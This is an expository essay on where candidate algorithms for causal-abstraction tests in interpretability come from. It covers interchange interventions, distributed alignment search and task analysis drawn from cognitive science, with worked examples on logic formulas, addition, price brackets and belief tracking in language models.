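# Finding candidate algorithms to test in causal interpretability

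## What a candidate model is, and why testing does not supply one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Anyone with access to the network can print out its weights and intermediate values, but billions of numbers explain very little, so researchers look for a short description of the computation that a person can follow and that is also true of the network. Causal abstraction is a way of checking such descriptions. A researcher writes down a small algorithm, claims that certain parts of the network carry out certain steps of it, and then changes what those parts compute to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the theory at length in *Causal Abstraction*. They want it to guard against "just-so" stories, which are plausible accounts with no connection to what happens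 inside the model.

Testing requires a candidate algorithm but does not supply one. Where the candidate comes from matters because many algorithms can usually compute the same function, and a network trained on examples could have learned any of them.

### The parts of the test

For an input x, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, its activations, one for each neuron in the layer. Cutting the network at one layer gives two functions:

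h = f(x), y = g(h)

Here h is the list of activations, f is everything the network computes up to that layer, and g is everything it computes after that. In the standard size of BERT, a language model from Google, h has 768 entries.

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each from others. In symbols:

M = (Σ, F)

Σ lists the variables and the values each may take, and F holds one rule per variable. The rules let us answer what-if questions. To find out what would follow if a variable X had the value 1, we replace the rule for X with 1 and recompute whatever depends on X. A neural network is also a causal model, with a great many variables. A candidate model is a small, untested causal model proposed as a description of the algorithm a network carries out.

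An alignment is a claim about which part of the network's activations holds which variable of the candidate model. For each variable X it names a set of activations Π(X) and a translation:

τ: values of Π(X) → values of X

Suppose a candidate for two-digit addition has a variable for the carry. The alignment might match that variable to a few neurons in some layer, and τ would turn their activations into "carry" or "no carry".

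An interchange intervention tests the claim by transplant. It takes two inputs, a base b and a source s. The researcher runs the network on s and records the activations in Π(X), then runs it on b with the recorded values in place of its own. The candidate model gets the same treatment: it processes b, but with X fixed at the value it had on s. If both the candidate and the alignment are right, the outputs agree:

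τ(network output on b, with Π(X) from s) = candidate output on b, with X from s

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give an example with 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source. Only the base needs a carry, so after the swap the candidate predicts 81 instead of 91.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that come out as the candidate predicts:

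IIA = (pairs of b and s on which the two outputs agree) ÷ (all pairs tested)

So far the alignment points at whole neurons. That is often too crude, because one neuron can take part in representing several things and one variable can spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for the variable in a rotated coordinate system. A rotation R turns the activations into new coordinates, the method swaps some of those, and R⁻¹ turns the result back:

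new h = R⁻¹( P₀ R f(b) + P₁ R f(s) )

P₁ keeps the coordinates that the alignment assigns to X, and P₀ keeps the rest. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains networks, changes R until the outputs after swaps are as close as possible to the candidate's predictions. The network and the candidate stay fixed.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS with a small network that computes p AND q. It has two hidden neurons, h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, and outputs True when h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. The candidate model has one variable for p and one for q. With (0,1) as the base input and (1,1) as the source, swapping in the source's value of p makes both of the candidate's variables true, so it predicts True. Swapping h1 in the network gives 0.60 +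 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the output is False and the candidate fails. But the weights only rotate the input by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden pair back by 20 degrees makes its first coordinate p. Swapping that coordinate and rotating the pair forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the output is True. The correct candidate failed the first test because the test swapped h1 instead of the coordinate that holds p.

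The gain can also be large on trained networks. In one of the paper's tasks, the network must judge whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. For a candidate that computes the two matches separately, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) later introduced a way to learn the number of coordinates to swap, which had still been chosen by hand.

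DAS has nothing to aim at without a candidate, though. The candidate's predictions are the target that gradient descent works towards.

### Two algorithms for one function

Puyin, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to judge a logical formula about six tokens (words or pieces of words). The formula depends on three true-or-false facts, o1, o2 and o3, each about whether two particular tokens match. The model got 99.7% of test cases right. At least two algorithms would do that job:

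H1: o4 = o1 AND o2, then y = o4 OR o3

H2: a = o1 OR o3 and b = o2 OR o3, then y = a AND b

H1 and H2 agree on all eight combinations of the facts, so no amount of watching inputs and outputs will decide between them. Interchange interventions can. Take (0,0,1) as the source, with 1 for true, and take (0,1,0) and (0,0,0) as two bases. Before any swap, the variables have these values:

| Input (o1,o2,o3) | o4 in H1 | a in H2 | b in H2 | y in both |
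|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (0,0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base (0,1,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now replace one variable at a time with its value from the source, and recompute y:

| Variable replaced | Belongs to | Value from source | y on base (0,1,0) | y on base (0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | both | 0 | False | False |
| o2 | both | 0 | False | False |
| o3 | both | 1 | True | True |
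| o4 | H1 | 0 | False | False |
| a | H2 | 1 | True | False |
| b | H2 | 1 | False | False |
| y | both | 1 | True | True |

Only swapping a gives True and then False. The source makes a true through o3, and the output then depends on whether b is true in the base, which is so for (0,1,0) but not for (0,0,0). No variable in H1 gives this result, alone or combined with others, because any set that includes o3 or y gives True twice and any other set gives False twice. So if a swap at some place in the network yields True and then False, H2 can account for it but H1 cannot.

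The same two swaps cannot confirm H1, because swapping its variable o4 gives False both times, and so would swapping a part of the network that has no influence on the output. Confirming H1 requires a different pair, such as the source (1,1,0) and the base (0,0,0), where replacing o4 turns the output True but replacing a alone or b alone leaves it False. In practice, researchers run DAS for each variable at many layers and token positions and compare IIAs over a large sample of pairs. Puyin and colleagues concluded that their GPT-2 runs H1.

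### What the scores leave open

All of this presupposes that somebody wrote H1 and H2 down, and they are not the only options. Here is another:

H3: d = o1 AND NOT o3, then y = o3 OR (d AND o2)

Suppose a network runs H3, which computes the same function as H1 and H2, but the researcher's list holds only H1 and H2. H3 gets no score because nobody tests it, while H1 gets a respectable-looking one. If the researcher claims that o4 is stored where the network actually stores d, H1's prediction is right for 56 of the 64 base-source pairs, an IIA of 0.875. The researcher cannot tell from this score that the network runs H3. Philosophers of science discuss the general problem of explanations nobody has thought of. In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues scored three rival candidates for the object-matching task and noted that there were obviously many more.

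A better test would not supply a candidate model, because abstraction is by definition a relation between a low-level model and a high-level one. Both models must be specified before anyone can ask whether the relation holds. This is true even in the very general account of abstraction that Lorenz and Tull (2026) develop in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*.

Middling scores are not much help to a researcher looking for clues. Suppose the network runs H1 and the researcher tests a, from H2. The swaps match the prediction in 44 of the 64 pairs (0.69) at the place that holds o4, and in 44 again at the place that holds o3. At a place with no effect on the output, they match in 48 pairs (0.75), because the candidate predicts that the output will stay the same for three pairs in four. From these scores, the researcher can't tell whether to move the alignment or throw out the candidate, let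 alone what to replace it with. In a real case, Puyin and colleagues tested for the final answer at a position before the end of the prompt and got an IIA of about 0.78, clearly better than chance but clearly not a success. They describe the usual workflow as "largely evaluative rather than constructive".

A candidate with a perfect IIA can still be misleading. Geiger, Wu and their co-authors also trained BERT to judge, for pairs of sentences that differ in one word, whether the first sentence makes the second true. A candidate with a variable for "this word entails that one", as *dog* entails *mammal*, reached an IIA of 1.00. Then they thought to try splitting the same activations into two parts, one for the identity of each word, and that scored up to 0.98. They interpreted this to mean that the activations store the two words' identities rather than a judgement about entailment. In the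 object-matching network, the same kind of split scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, so that network seems to store the relation itself.

A plainly false candidate can also pass. Sutter and colleagues made up a rule of English, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, and looked for it in Pythia-1b, a small language model. They found it using an alignment slightly more flexible than a rotation, and swapping the supposed variable changed the verb. They attribute this to the learned alignment, which couples a direction in the activations that separates the inputs by gender with an unrelated direction that pushes the verb towards singular or plural. They call the result a parasite feature.

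That example is harmless because no one would seriously propose the rule, but the carry in addition is more worrying. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A carry variable can be found in it with the more flexible alignment but not with a plain rotation. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions matched to that variable, accuracy was still 98.8%, against 99.1% after deleting two random ones. They acknowledge that networks can compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use that variable. Restricting the alignment to rotations reduces the risk of finding a variable the model doesn't use, but does not remove it, since they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions.

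### Where candidates come from

Several recent papers describe current practice as hypothesis testing by experts. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, call it a "hypothesis-testing paradigm: an expert proposes a candidate high-level model" and then checks whether the network implements it. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) also observes that the researcher supplies the structure. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order of work "what-then-where", since the researcher starts with the algorithm and then searches for its place in the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) presents DAS, too, as a test of the hypothesis that some transformation of the activations separates them into one subspace per variable, plus a remainder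 that does not matter.

Researchers disagree about how heavy a burden this puts on the expert. Geiger and colleagues write that in many contexts it is "quite straightforward to devise simple algorithms" for a task. Saulus and colleagues suggest that this depends on the task. People can propose a logic for two-digit addition because they have mastered addition, but they cannot do the same for a network that predicts how proteins fold. Each side seems right about its own examples. Even when the task is easy, the toy formula suggests that the expert may be tempted to stop after writing down one good algorithm.

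A researcher who needs candidates would probably start with the task, which takes the least work to study, and ask what function the network must compute and which algorithms compute it. Textbooks or psychologists' accounts of how humans solve the problem often describe some of these algorithms already, and those only need rewriting as causal models. The next step is to study the network's behaviour, since a pattern of errors can rule out an algorithm that would not produce it. After that, the researcher has to look inside the network, where candidates can come from the weights, from feature dictionaries (learned sets of directions in the activations, each meant to represent one recognisable property) or from attribution graphs, which estimate how much the features active on one prompt contribute to one another.

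If a candidate fits some inputs and fails on others, the researcher may be able to use the failures to repair it, which is how Puyin and colleagues arrived at H1. When working by hand no longer produces better candidates, researchers can use more automatic methods. Some extract a program from the trained network, and others learn a high-level model directly from its activations, without an expert proposing one. Researchers can also use language-model agents, which propose an explanation, test it and try again.

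## Analysing the task first, as cognitive science does

For about seventy years, cognitive scientists have tried to work out which algorithm a mind runs. Much like interpretability researchers, they find that too many algorithms fit what they can observe. One response is to study the problem before studying the mind that solves it. David Marr's *Vision* (1982), a book about how brains turn images into useful descriptions of the world, makes the best-known case for this approach.

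Marr thought that completely understanding an information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents inputs and outputs and which procedure turns one into the other. The implementation level covers the hardware.

His example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. What it computes is addition. It adds, instead of multiplying, because shoppers expect a bill to obey certain rules:

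- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price alone.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately makes no difference.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

For the second level, Marr suggests writing numbers in ordinary digits, adding the units first and carrying when the sum exceeds 9. The third level is the wires and transistors. A child adding on paper may use the same algorithm on very different hardware.

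Marr emphasized the first level most. He compared a researcher who looks at nothing but neurons to someone who hopes to explain how birds fly from their feathers alone. The shape of a feather makes sense only to a person who already knows some aerodynamics.

### From a function to a list of algorithms

Marr's claim that the four shopping rules define addition, as a mathematical theorem, is not quite right if taken literally. Suppose a faulty register adds each column of digits and drops the carries, so that 27 and 64 come to 81 instead of 91. Zero still changes nothing, and order and grouping still don't matter. Every price also has a refund that cancels it. For 64 the refund is 46, since both columns then add up to 10 and leave 0. The register follows all four rules but gives the wrong total. To exclude it we need another rule, for instance that raising a price by one cent raises the total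 by one cent. For whole numbers of cents, that rule and the rule for zero are enough to define addition.

So a task analysis can fail at its first step, if the analyst describes the task too loosely. Once the function is settled, though, the faulty register drops out, along with every other method that computes something else. Plenty of methods remain:

| Method for adding two-digit numbers | What it keeps track of on the way |
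|---|---|
| Add the units, carry if needed, add the tens | Sum of the units, carry, sum of the tens |
| Start at one number and count up by the other | Running total, steps left |
| Convert to binary, add, convert back | Binary digits, binary carries |
| Look the pair up in a table of 10,000 sums | Nothing except the pair |

Correct addition alone doesn't show which of the methods in these rows a network uses. The carry that Sutter and colleagues looked for in Llama 3.1 is part of the first method, and a network can add perfectly without one.

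Marr's remarks on the second level also suggest a way to draw up such a list. He notes that there is usually a wide choice of representation, that the choice of algorithm often depends on the representation, and that even one representation usually permits several algorithms. An analyst can therefore vary the representation first and then the algorithm. The operations that a representation makes easy are a clue to which algorithms would suit it. For example, it is easy to recognize powers of 10 in decimal and powers of 2 in binary, but hard to multiply in Roman numerals.

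Knowing the hardware narrows the list of candidate algorithms a little. Marr (1976) wrote in a working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, that the choice of algorithm depends on the problem and on the available mechanisms. A network that has to answer in one pass through 12 layers would struggle to add 64 by counting up one at a time. But Marr described the levels as only loosely coupled, and his work with Tomaso Poggio on stereo vision, the recovery of depth from two eyes, is an example. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use their first algorithm. They kept their account of what the brain computes and wrote a second algorithm, which fitted the experiments better.

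### Problem spaces

Marr's examples are mostly quick, automatic processes, whereas Allen Newell and Herbert Simon studied puzzles that take people minutes and many separate steps. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would predict a solver's performance on specified tasks and explain which processes produce it. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), early cognitive scientists of this school thought that behaviourism explained too little and that neuroscience was premature until someone knew which algorithms the neurons carry out.

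Their task analysis turns a task into a problem space: a set of states, the moves that lead from one state to another, a start and a goal. The psychologist John R. Anderson (1993) calls the state probably the most basic term in the whole scheme. Take the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a pile of discs from the left peg to the right one, one disc at a time, using a middle peg and never putting a disc on a smaller one. With three discs there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states, and the shortest solution takes seven moves. At least three programs find it:

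- The first works with subgoals. To move the largest disc it must clear the two smaller ones out of the way, which sets a smaller problem of the same kind. It keeps a list of unfinished subgoals.
- The second moves the smallest disc on every odd-numbered move, always in the same direction around the pegs, and makes the only other legal move in between. All it remembers is whose turn it is.
- The third has memorised the seven moves and keeps its place in the list.

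All three make the same moves, but they would give different causal models because they keep track of different things. The method takes the states, moves and goal as input and yields programs that can get from start to goal. Newell and Simon compared such programs with what people said when they thought aloud while solving a problem, but a small network can't think aloud.

A solver may work in a different space from the analyst's. In the nine-dot puzzle, the task is to connect nine dots arranged in a square with four straight lines, without lifting the pencil. People tend to consider only lines that stay inside the square, and listing every way of searching among those lines would miss the solution. An analyst could similarly miss a network's algorithm if the network represents the positions of the discs in a way the analyst never considered.

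### Optimal behaviour, and what it costs

In *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991), Anderson proposed to predict behaviour from the statistical structure of the environment instead of from assumptions about the structure of the mind. In his method, rational analysis, the researcher specifies the goal, models the environment, assumes as little as possible about computational limits, and derives the best possible behaviour. The researcher then compares this prediction with experiments and revises the assumptions if the two disagree.

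Suppose the task is to predict the next toss of a coin whose bias is unknown, where every bias is equally likely at the outset. After k heads in n tosses, the best prediction is:

P(heads next) = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After 7 heads in 10 tosses this gives 8/12, or about 0.67. The order of the tosses doesn't appear in the formula, so a method that gives extra weight to recent tosses is not optimal here. One method that is optimal keeps the two counts and divides at the end. Another keeps only n and the current prediction p, starting from ½, and adjusts p after each toss x, where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails:

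new p = p + (x − p) ÷ (n + 3)

Here n is the number of tosses before the new one. The two methods always give the same result, but only the first has a variable for the number of heads.

Rational analysis derives a function from a goal and an environment. It stops at Marr's first (computational) level, but it helps with the second (algorithmic) level by identifying the information that any successful algorithm must preserve. Researchers then know which variables to try first.

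Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, try to go the rest of the way. They start from the difficulty that infinitely many mechanisms could generate any given behaviour. Traditionally a theorist imagines some mechanisms and tests those. They would rather derive them from the problem and the resources available to solve it. After describing the problem, the analyst specifies a class H of algorithms that the mind could run and a cost for running each. The proposed algorithm is then

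h* = the h in H with the highest E[u(result)] − E[cost]

where u is how good the result is and E is an average over the cases that come up. The analyst tests the predictions of h* and refines the assumptions where they fail.

To see the trade-off, go back to 27 + 64. Say an exact answer is worth 1 and a rough one 0.5, and charge for each step:

| Method | Steps | Value if a step costs 0.01 | Value if a step costs 0.3 |
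|---|---|---|---|
| Add with a carry | 3 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Count up from 64 | 27 | 0.73 | −7.10 |
| Add the tens and ignore the units | 1 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The output is a ranked list, which the other methods don't provide. It also includes adding only the tens, which the first-level analysis had ruled out because it isn't addition. Including it is useful when the solver makes mistakes. Lieder and Griffiths use the same reasoning to explain why people often take the first option that is good enough without looking at the rest.

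However, the ranking is only as good as the assumptions about how much each resource matters. For people, the main constraint is often time. A network that answers in one pass takes the same time whatever it computes and gains nothing by leaving layers idle, so depth acts more like a hard limit than a reason to prefer shorter algorithms. Room in the activations might be scarcer, but this is hard to know in advance, and a wrong guess changes the ranking. Training also isn't guaranteed to find the best trade-off. Lieder and Griffiths themselves say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

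### Which task does a language model solve?

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's scheme to language models. They place the training objective, which for most of training is to predict the next token, at the computational level. Studies of errors and similarity judgements belong to the algorithmic level, and interventions on activations, such as those in causal abstraction, belong to the implementation level. Starting from the objective makes sense because people wrote it down, so it is one of the few things about a language model that anyone understands well. The paper also connects the objective to the analysis in the coin example, because a model can predict the next token from a summary of the earlier text that is sufficient for the prediction.

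A model's objective is often not the task that the analyst has in mind. Ku and colleagues describe experiments by McCoy and others in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but only 17% when it was 29. It decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the message was a likely sentence and in 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Newer models may well count to 29 without trouble, but the explanation matters more than the scores. The number 30 is more common in text than 29. Suppose a model's count is too imprecise to distinguish lists of 29 and 30 letters, and "30" is ten times as common as "29". The best guess for both lists is then 30, with a probability of 10/11, so the model gets the 30-letter list right and the 29-letter list wrong.

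An analyst who began with "count the letters" would be trying to explain the wrong phenomenon. They would write down various ways of keeping a tally, none with a variable for how common the answer is, though the true algorithm would probably have one. *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, a philosophical reading of Marr, describes the job of his first level as marking out the phenomenon to be explained.

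The training objective, "predict the next token", is too broad to suggest the steps of any particular algorithm, and developers train chat models further on other objectives. A sensible compromise is to analyse the narrow task and then ask what training would add to it or distort.

Task analysis also assumes that the network solves its task well. That holds for the GPT-2 model that Puyin and colleagues trained on the logical formula, but it often fails elsewhere. For any two events A and B,

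P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

but when researchers asked GPT-4 for the four probabilities, the sum was systematically off, much as it is for people. Ku and colleagues reply that knowing the ideal answer is useful even then, because the deviations show where a different kind of explanation is needed. This seems right, although a list made up only of algorithms that solve the task perfectly will not contain the one that produced the deviations.

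Some linguists have a more general complaint. Nair and Phillips argue that if a model matches human behaviour at the computational level, nothing yet follows about the algorithm. Resnik doubts that language models are useful as models of cognition at any of Marr's levels. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies to these and other commentaries on what language models can teach linguistics. It points to cases where different architectures arrive at similar representations, and claims that these make good hypotheses about the brain. The toy formula supports the critics, but a list of candidates consists of hypotheses, which need much less support than conclusions.

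### Algorithms without tidy symbols

Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, have a deeper objection to the methods so far, which all produce algorithms made of discrete steps and nameable variables. Rumelhart, Hinton and McClelland argued in 1986 that the success of neural networks lets psychology do without symbols and state its theories in terms of the network's own computation. McClelland and others later suggested that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation at all. If that is true of a trained network, the list of candidates lacks the right algorithm because none exists, or at least none short enough to write on a page.

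*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) offers a partial answer. It reports that the representations of a wide range of networks have a symbolic structure that nobody built in, of a kind called a tensor product representation. To store the list "cat, dog" in this way, one multiplies a vector for each word by a vector for its position and adds the results:

cat ⊗ first + dog ⊗ second

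The sum is a single block of numbers, but a simple linear calculation can still recover the first word from it. In the networks, a further linear transformation obscures the structure. Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, had already argued that symbols matter in the training of such systems.

The 2026 paper finds that networks implement symbol systems, but only approximately. Variables such as "first word" are therefore reasonable to propose, but even a good candidate may score below a perfect IIA. A researcher who allows for this will also accept some wrong candidates, as could have happened with the toy formula.

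### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the chip used in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines, and treated three video games as its behaviours. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game from starting, and 186 stopped exactly one game. The transistors in this last group carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that some games happen to need when they start up, so it would be wrong to call one of them the Donkey Kong transistor. Other transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it.

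Their discussion section includes a warning for anyone who works from candidates. If the brain is simple, a person can guess a model, test it, and eventually reach the right one. If it isn't, they write, "this approach may not ever converge". There are an enormous number of possible models, and each failed guess rules out very few of them.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" notes that its researchers could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them, and that testing for a structure is fairly easy for someone who can hypothesise the right one. This supports analysing the task first, but engineers know about adders because they design chips that way, and nobody designed the algorithms in a trained network. Analysing Donkey Kong, a game the chip ran, would also have produced barrels, ladders and a jumping man rather than an adder, because the game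 is in the program that the chip reads, and the chip itself only fetches and executes instructions.

Jonas and Kording think their experiments would have meant more if they could have made the chip perform a single operation over and over. Interpretability researchers can come much closer to that, because they choose every input and can give the network thousands of sums and nothing else. They then only have to analyse a task as small as addition, and people have already worked out how they do many tasks of that size.

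## Writing human algorithms as causal models

To test a textbook algorithm with interchange interventions, a researcher has to rewrite its list of instructions as a set of variables whose values can be swapped. This takes little technical skill, but the choices involved affect what a good score means later. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which a network takes three digits and outputs their sum.

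### The procedure on a small sum

1. State the function and the inputs it covers. Here x, y and z are whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the output is x + y + z.
2. List at least two algorithms that compute it. Candidate A adds x and y first. Candidate B adds y and z first.
3. Name the intermediate variables and their possible values. A needs a variable S and B needs a variable T, and each can be any whole number from 0 to 18.
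4. Write a rule for every variable, then run the candidate on plenty of inputs to check that it computes the right function.
5. Find pairs of inputs for which the candidates predict different outputs after a swap.
6. Add trivial rivals, which anything worth believing should beat.

Step 4 gives:

A: S = x + y, then output = S + z

B: T = y + z, then output = x + T

Step 5 is easy to get wrong. The 2021 paper illustrates a swap with (1,2,3) as the base and (4,5,6) as the source. Replacing S gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and replacing T gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, so this pair can't separate A from B. (The paper considers only A, so it didn't need to.) With (4,5,7) as the source, A predicts 12 and B predicts 13. The two candidates agree whenever x and z change by the same amount between base and source, which happens for about 7% of random pairs. When the output is only yes or no, candidates agree much more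 often, so the choice of pairs matters more.

For step 6, one trivial rival has a single variable that holds the final answer. Replacing it with the value from (4,5,7) gives 16, the source's answer. Another has a variable with no influence, so the output stays at 6. Every network has places that behave in these two ways. Swapping activations near the output produces the source's answer, and many other places have no effect on the task. In their 2025 account of the theory, Geiger and colleagues also treat an ordinary test of inputs and outputs as a causal model, whose only variables are the input and the output.

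### Where the practice began

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied what the word "not" does to the task from the *dog* and *mammal* example, judging whether one sentence makes another true. If the children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. Negation turns this around: if the children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. The candidate needs one intermediate variable with two values:

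r = the direction of entailment between the two words

output = r if the sentences contain no "not", otherwise the reverse of r

It predicts that replacing r with the opposite value always flips the output, and that replacing it with the same value never does.

A version of BERT trained on general data got 94.4% of the pairs without "not" right and 2.2% of the pairs with it. A rule that ignores "not" and returns r would behave about the same. After further training on negated sentences, the network got 90% right on negated pairs whose changed words had not appeared with "not" during that training. To test whether it had learned the full algorithm, the researchers considered 36 places where BERT might store r, picked the most promising one, and swapped the activations there for every pair among 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps.

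The candidate algorithm did not fit the whole dataset. The researchers found four groups, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, within which every swap came out as predicted. The largest group is less than 4% of the examples, but the match is not an accident, because if swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below one hundred-millionth. They noted that BERT might store r in different places for different inputs, and that whole vectors might be too coarse a unit.

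Geiger and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general method and recommended adapting candidates from linguistics and cognitive science. Their dataset paired sentences containing "every", "some", "no" and "not", such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". Their candidate algorithm was a tree that works out the relations between matching words, combines these into relations between phrases, and ends with the relation between the sentences. They already had this algorithm because it had produced the correct answers in the dataset.

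They tested the tree one variable at a time, using a separate small model for each phrase. One model, for example, computes the relation between the two object phrases and leaves the rest of the calculation unnamed. To avoid crediting locations in the network that have no effect, they counted a group of examples only if the candidate predicted a change of output for at least one pair in it. For almost every variable, BERT matched the candidate on a significant share of 1,000 examples. An LSTM, an older type of network, matched on far fewer when given the same sentences and was also much worse at the task (46% against BERT's 88%). The comparison supports the claim that BERT's success is related to the tree, but it does not test the tree against another algorithm.

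When a hand-written candidate only partly fits a network, a researcher can revise the candidate or change the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposed the second option, training BERT to fully represent the tree's variables in the hope that it would then solve the task perfectly. This may be a good way to build a network, but it doesn't show what the original one does.

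### Four candidates for price tagging

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) wrote several candidate algorithms for one task, which makes their study a better example of the procedure. They gave Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters, an amount between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars and asked it to say yes if the amount lay inside a bracket, such as 3.50 to 8.50 dollars, and no otherwise. They used only brackets between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide, where Alpaca was right 85% of the time, because it made too many errors on narrower or wider ones.

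All four candidates solve the task perfectly. The table works each of them out for an amount of 7.00 and a bracket from 3.50 to 8.50:

| Candidate | Variables to look for | Values here | Rule for "Yes" | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | L: is the amount above the lower bound? | True | L, and 7.00 is below 8.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and Right Boundary | L, and R: is the amount below the upper bound? | True, True | L and R | 0.86 |
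| Mid-point Distance | m: the middle of the bracket | 6.00 | 7.00 is at most 2.50 from m | 0.70 |
| Bracket Identity | B: the two bounds together | 3.50 to 8.50 | 7.00 lies within B | 0.72 |

In the third candidate, 2.50 is half the width of the bracket. The researchers looked only for m, so the half-width always comes from the base input.

Without a swap, the four rows all produce "Yes". To separate them, keep this input as the base and take one variable at a time from four different sources:

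| Variable replaced | Source: 4.00 in 5.00–9.00 | Source: 9.50 in 5.00–9.00 | Source: 2.00 in 0.50–4.50 | Source: 5.00 in 4.00–6.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| m | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The final answer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Something with no influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For m in the last column, the middle of the bracket from 4.00 to 6.80 is 5.40. This is 1.60 away from 7.00, which is within 2.50, so the answer stays "Yes". Replacing B makes the bracket end at 6.80, and the answer becomes "No". No two rows are the same, so these four sources are enough to tell the six possibilities apart if the network follows one of them exactly.

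The two boundary candidates scored about as high as the model's own accuracy allows. An IIA of 0.90 can exceed an accuracy of 0.85 because a swap sometimes corrects an input that the model would have got wrong. With a random rotation in place of the learned one, the boundary candidates scored about 0.50 and the other two about 0.60, so the learned rotation improved Mid-point Distance by only 0.10 and Bracket Identity by only 0.12. DAS also reached 0.69 on a network with random weights, which cannot do the task.

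That last number is a reason for caution, because a search over a rotation with 16.8 million parameters can find structure by chance. To test for this, the researchers learned an alignment in one setting and reused it in another. They found L with the bracket fixed at 5.49 to 8.49, then applied the same rotation to a bracket from 2.51 to 5.51, and the IIA was 0.95. The alignment for L and R also worked, with an IIA of 0.83, when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". On the random network, the IIA of the reused alignments fell to zero. This is good evidence that Alpaca checks the boundaries. The researchers also acknowledged that they could miss the true algorithm because they were "limited by the space of causal models we think to test ourselves".

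### Tracking what characters believe

Most people can describe how they compare an amount with two bounds. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote a candidate algorithm for tracking what others believe, which people do without noticing how. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The prompt ends with a question, such as what Carla believes the cup contains. If the character in the question did not see the container being filled, the correct answer is "unknown".

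An obvious algorithm finds the drink that goes with Carla and the cup and copies the word "coffee" to the answer. The researchers' candidate takes a detour through numbers:

1. Number the characters, the containers and the drinks by order of appearance.
2. Label each drink with the numbers of its character and container. Beer gets (1,1) and coffee gets (2,2).
3. Turn the question into a pair of numbers in the same way. Carla and the cup give (2,2).
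4. Let p be the number of the drink whose label matches. Here p = 2.
5. Answer with drink number p, which is coffee.

They call the matching in steps 4 and 5 a lookback because the network stores a label with a piece of information and later uses a copy of the label to find that information.

Both algorithms answer every such question correctly, but they predict different answers after a swap. Take a source story in which Carla and the cup come first and the cup holds tea. The question is the same, so the source's answer is "tea", and its p is 1. The swap moves the activations at the end of the source prompt into the original story. If the network copies words, it should then answer "tea". If those activations hold p, it should fetch drink number 1 of the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. In Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, swaps between layers 34 and 52 consistently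 produced "beer". Swaps after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs, as the candidate predicts once the network has fetched the word.

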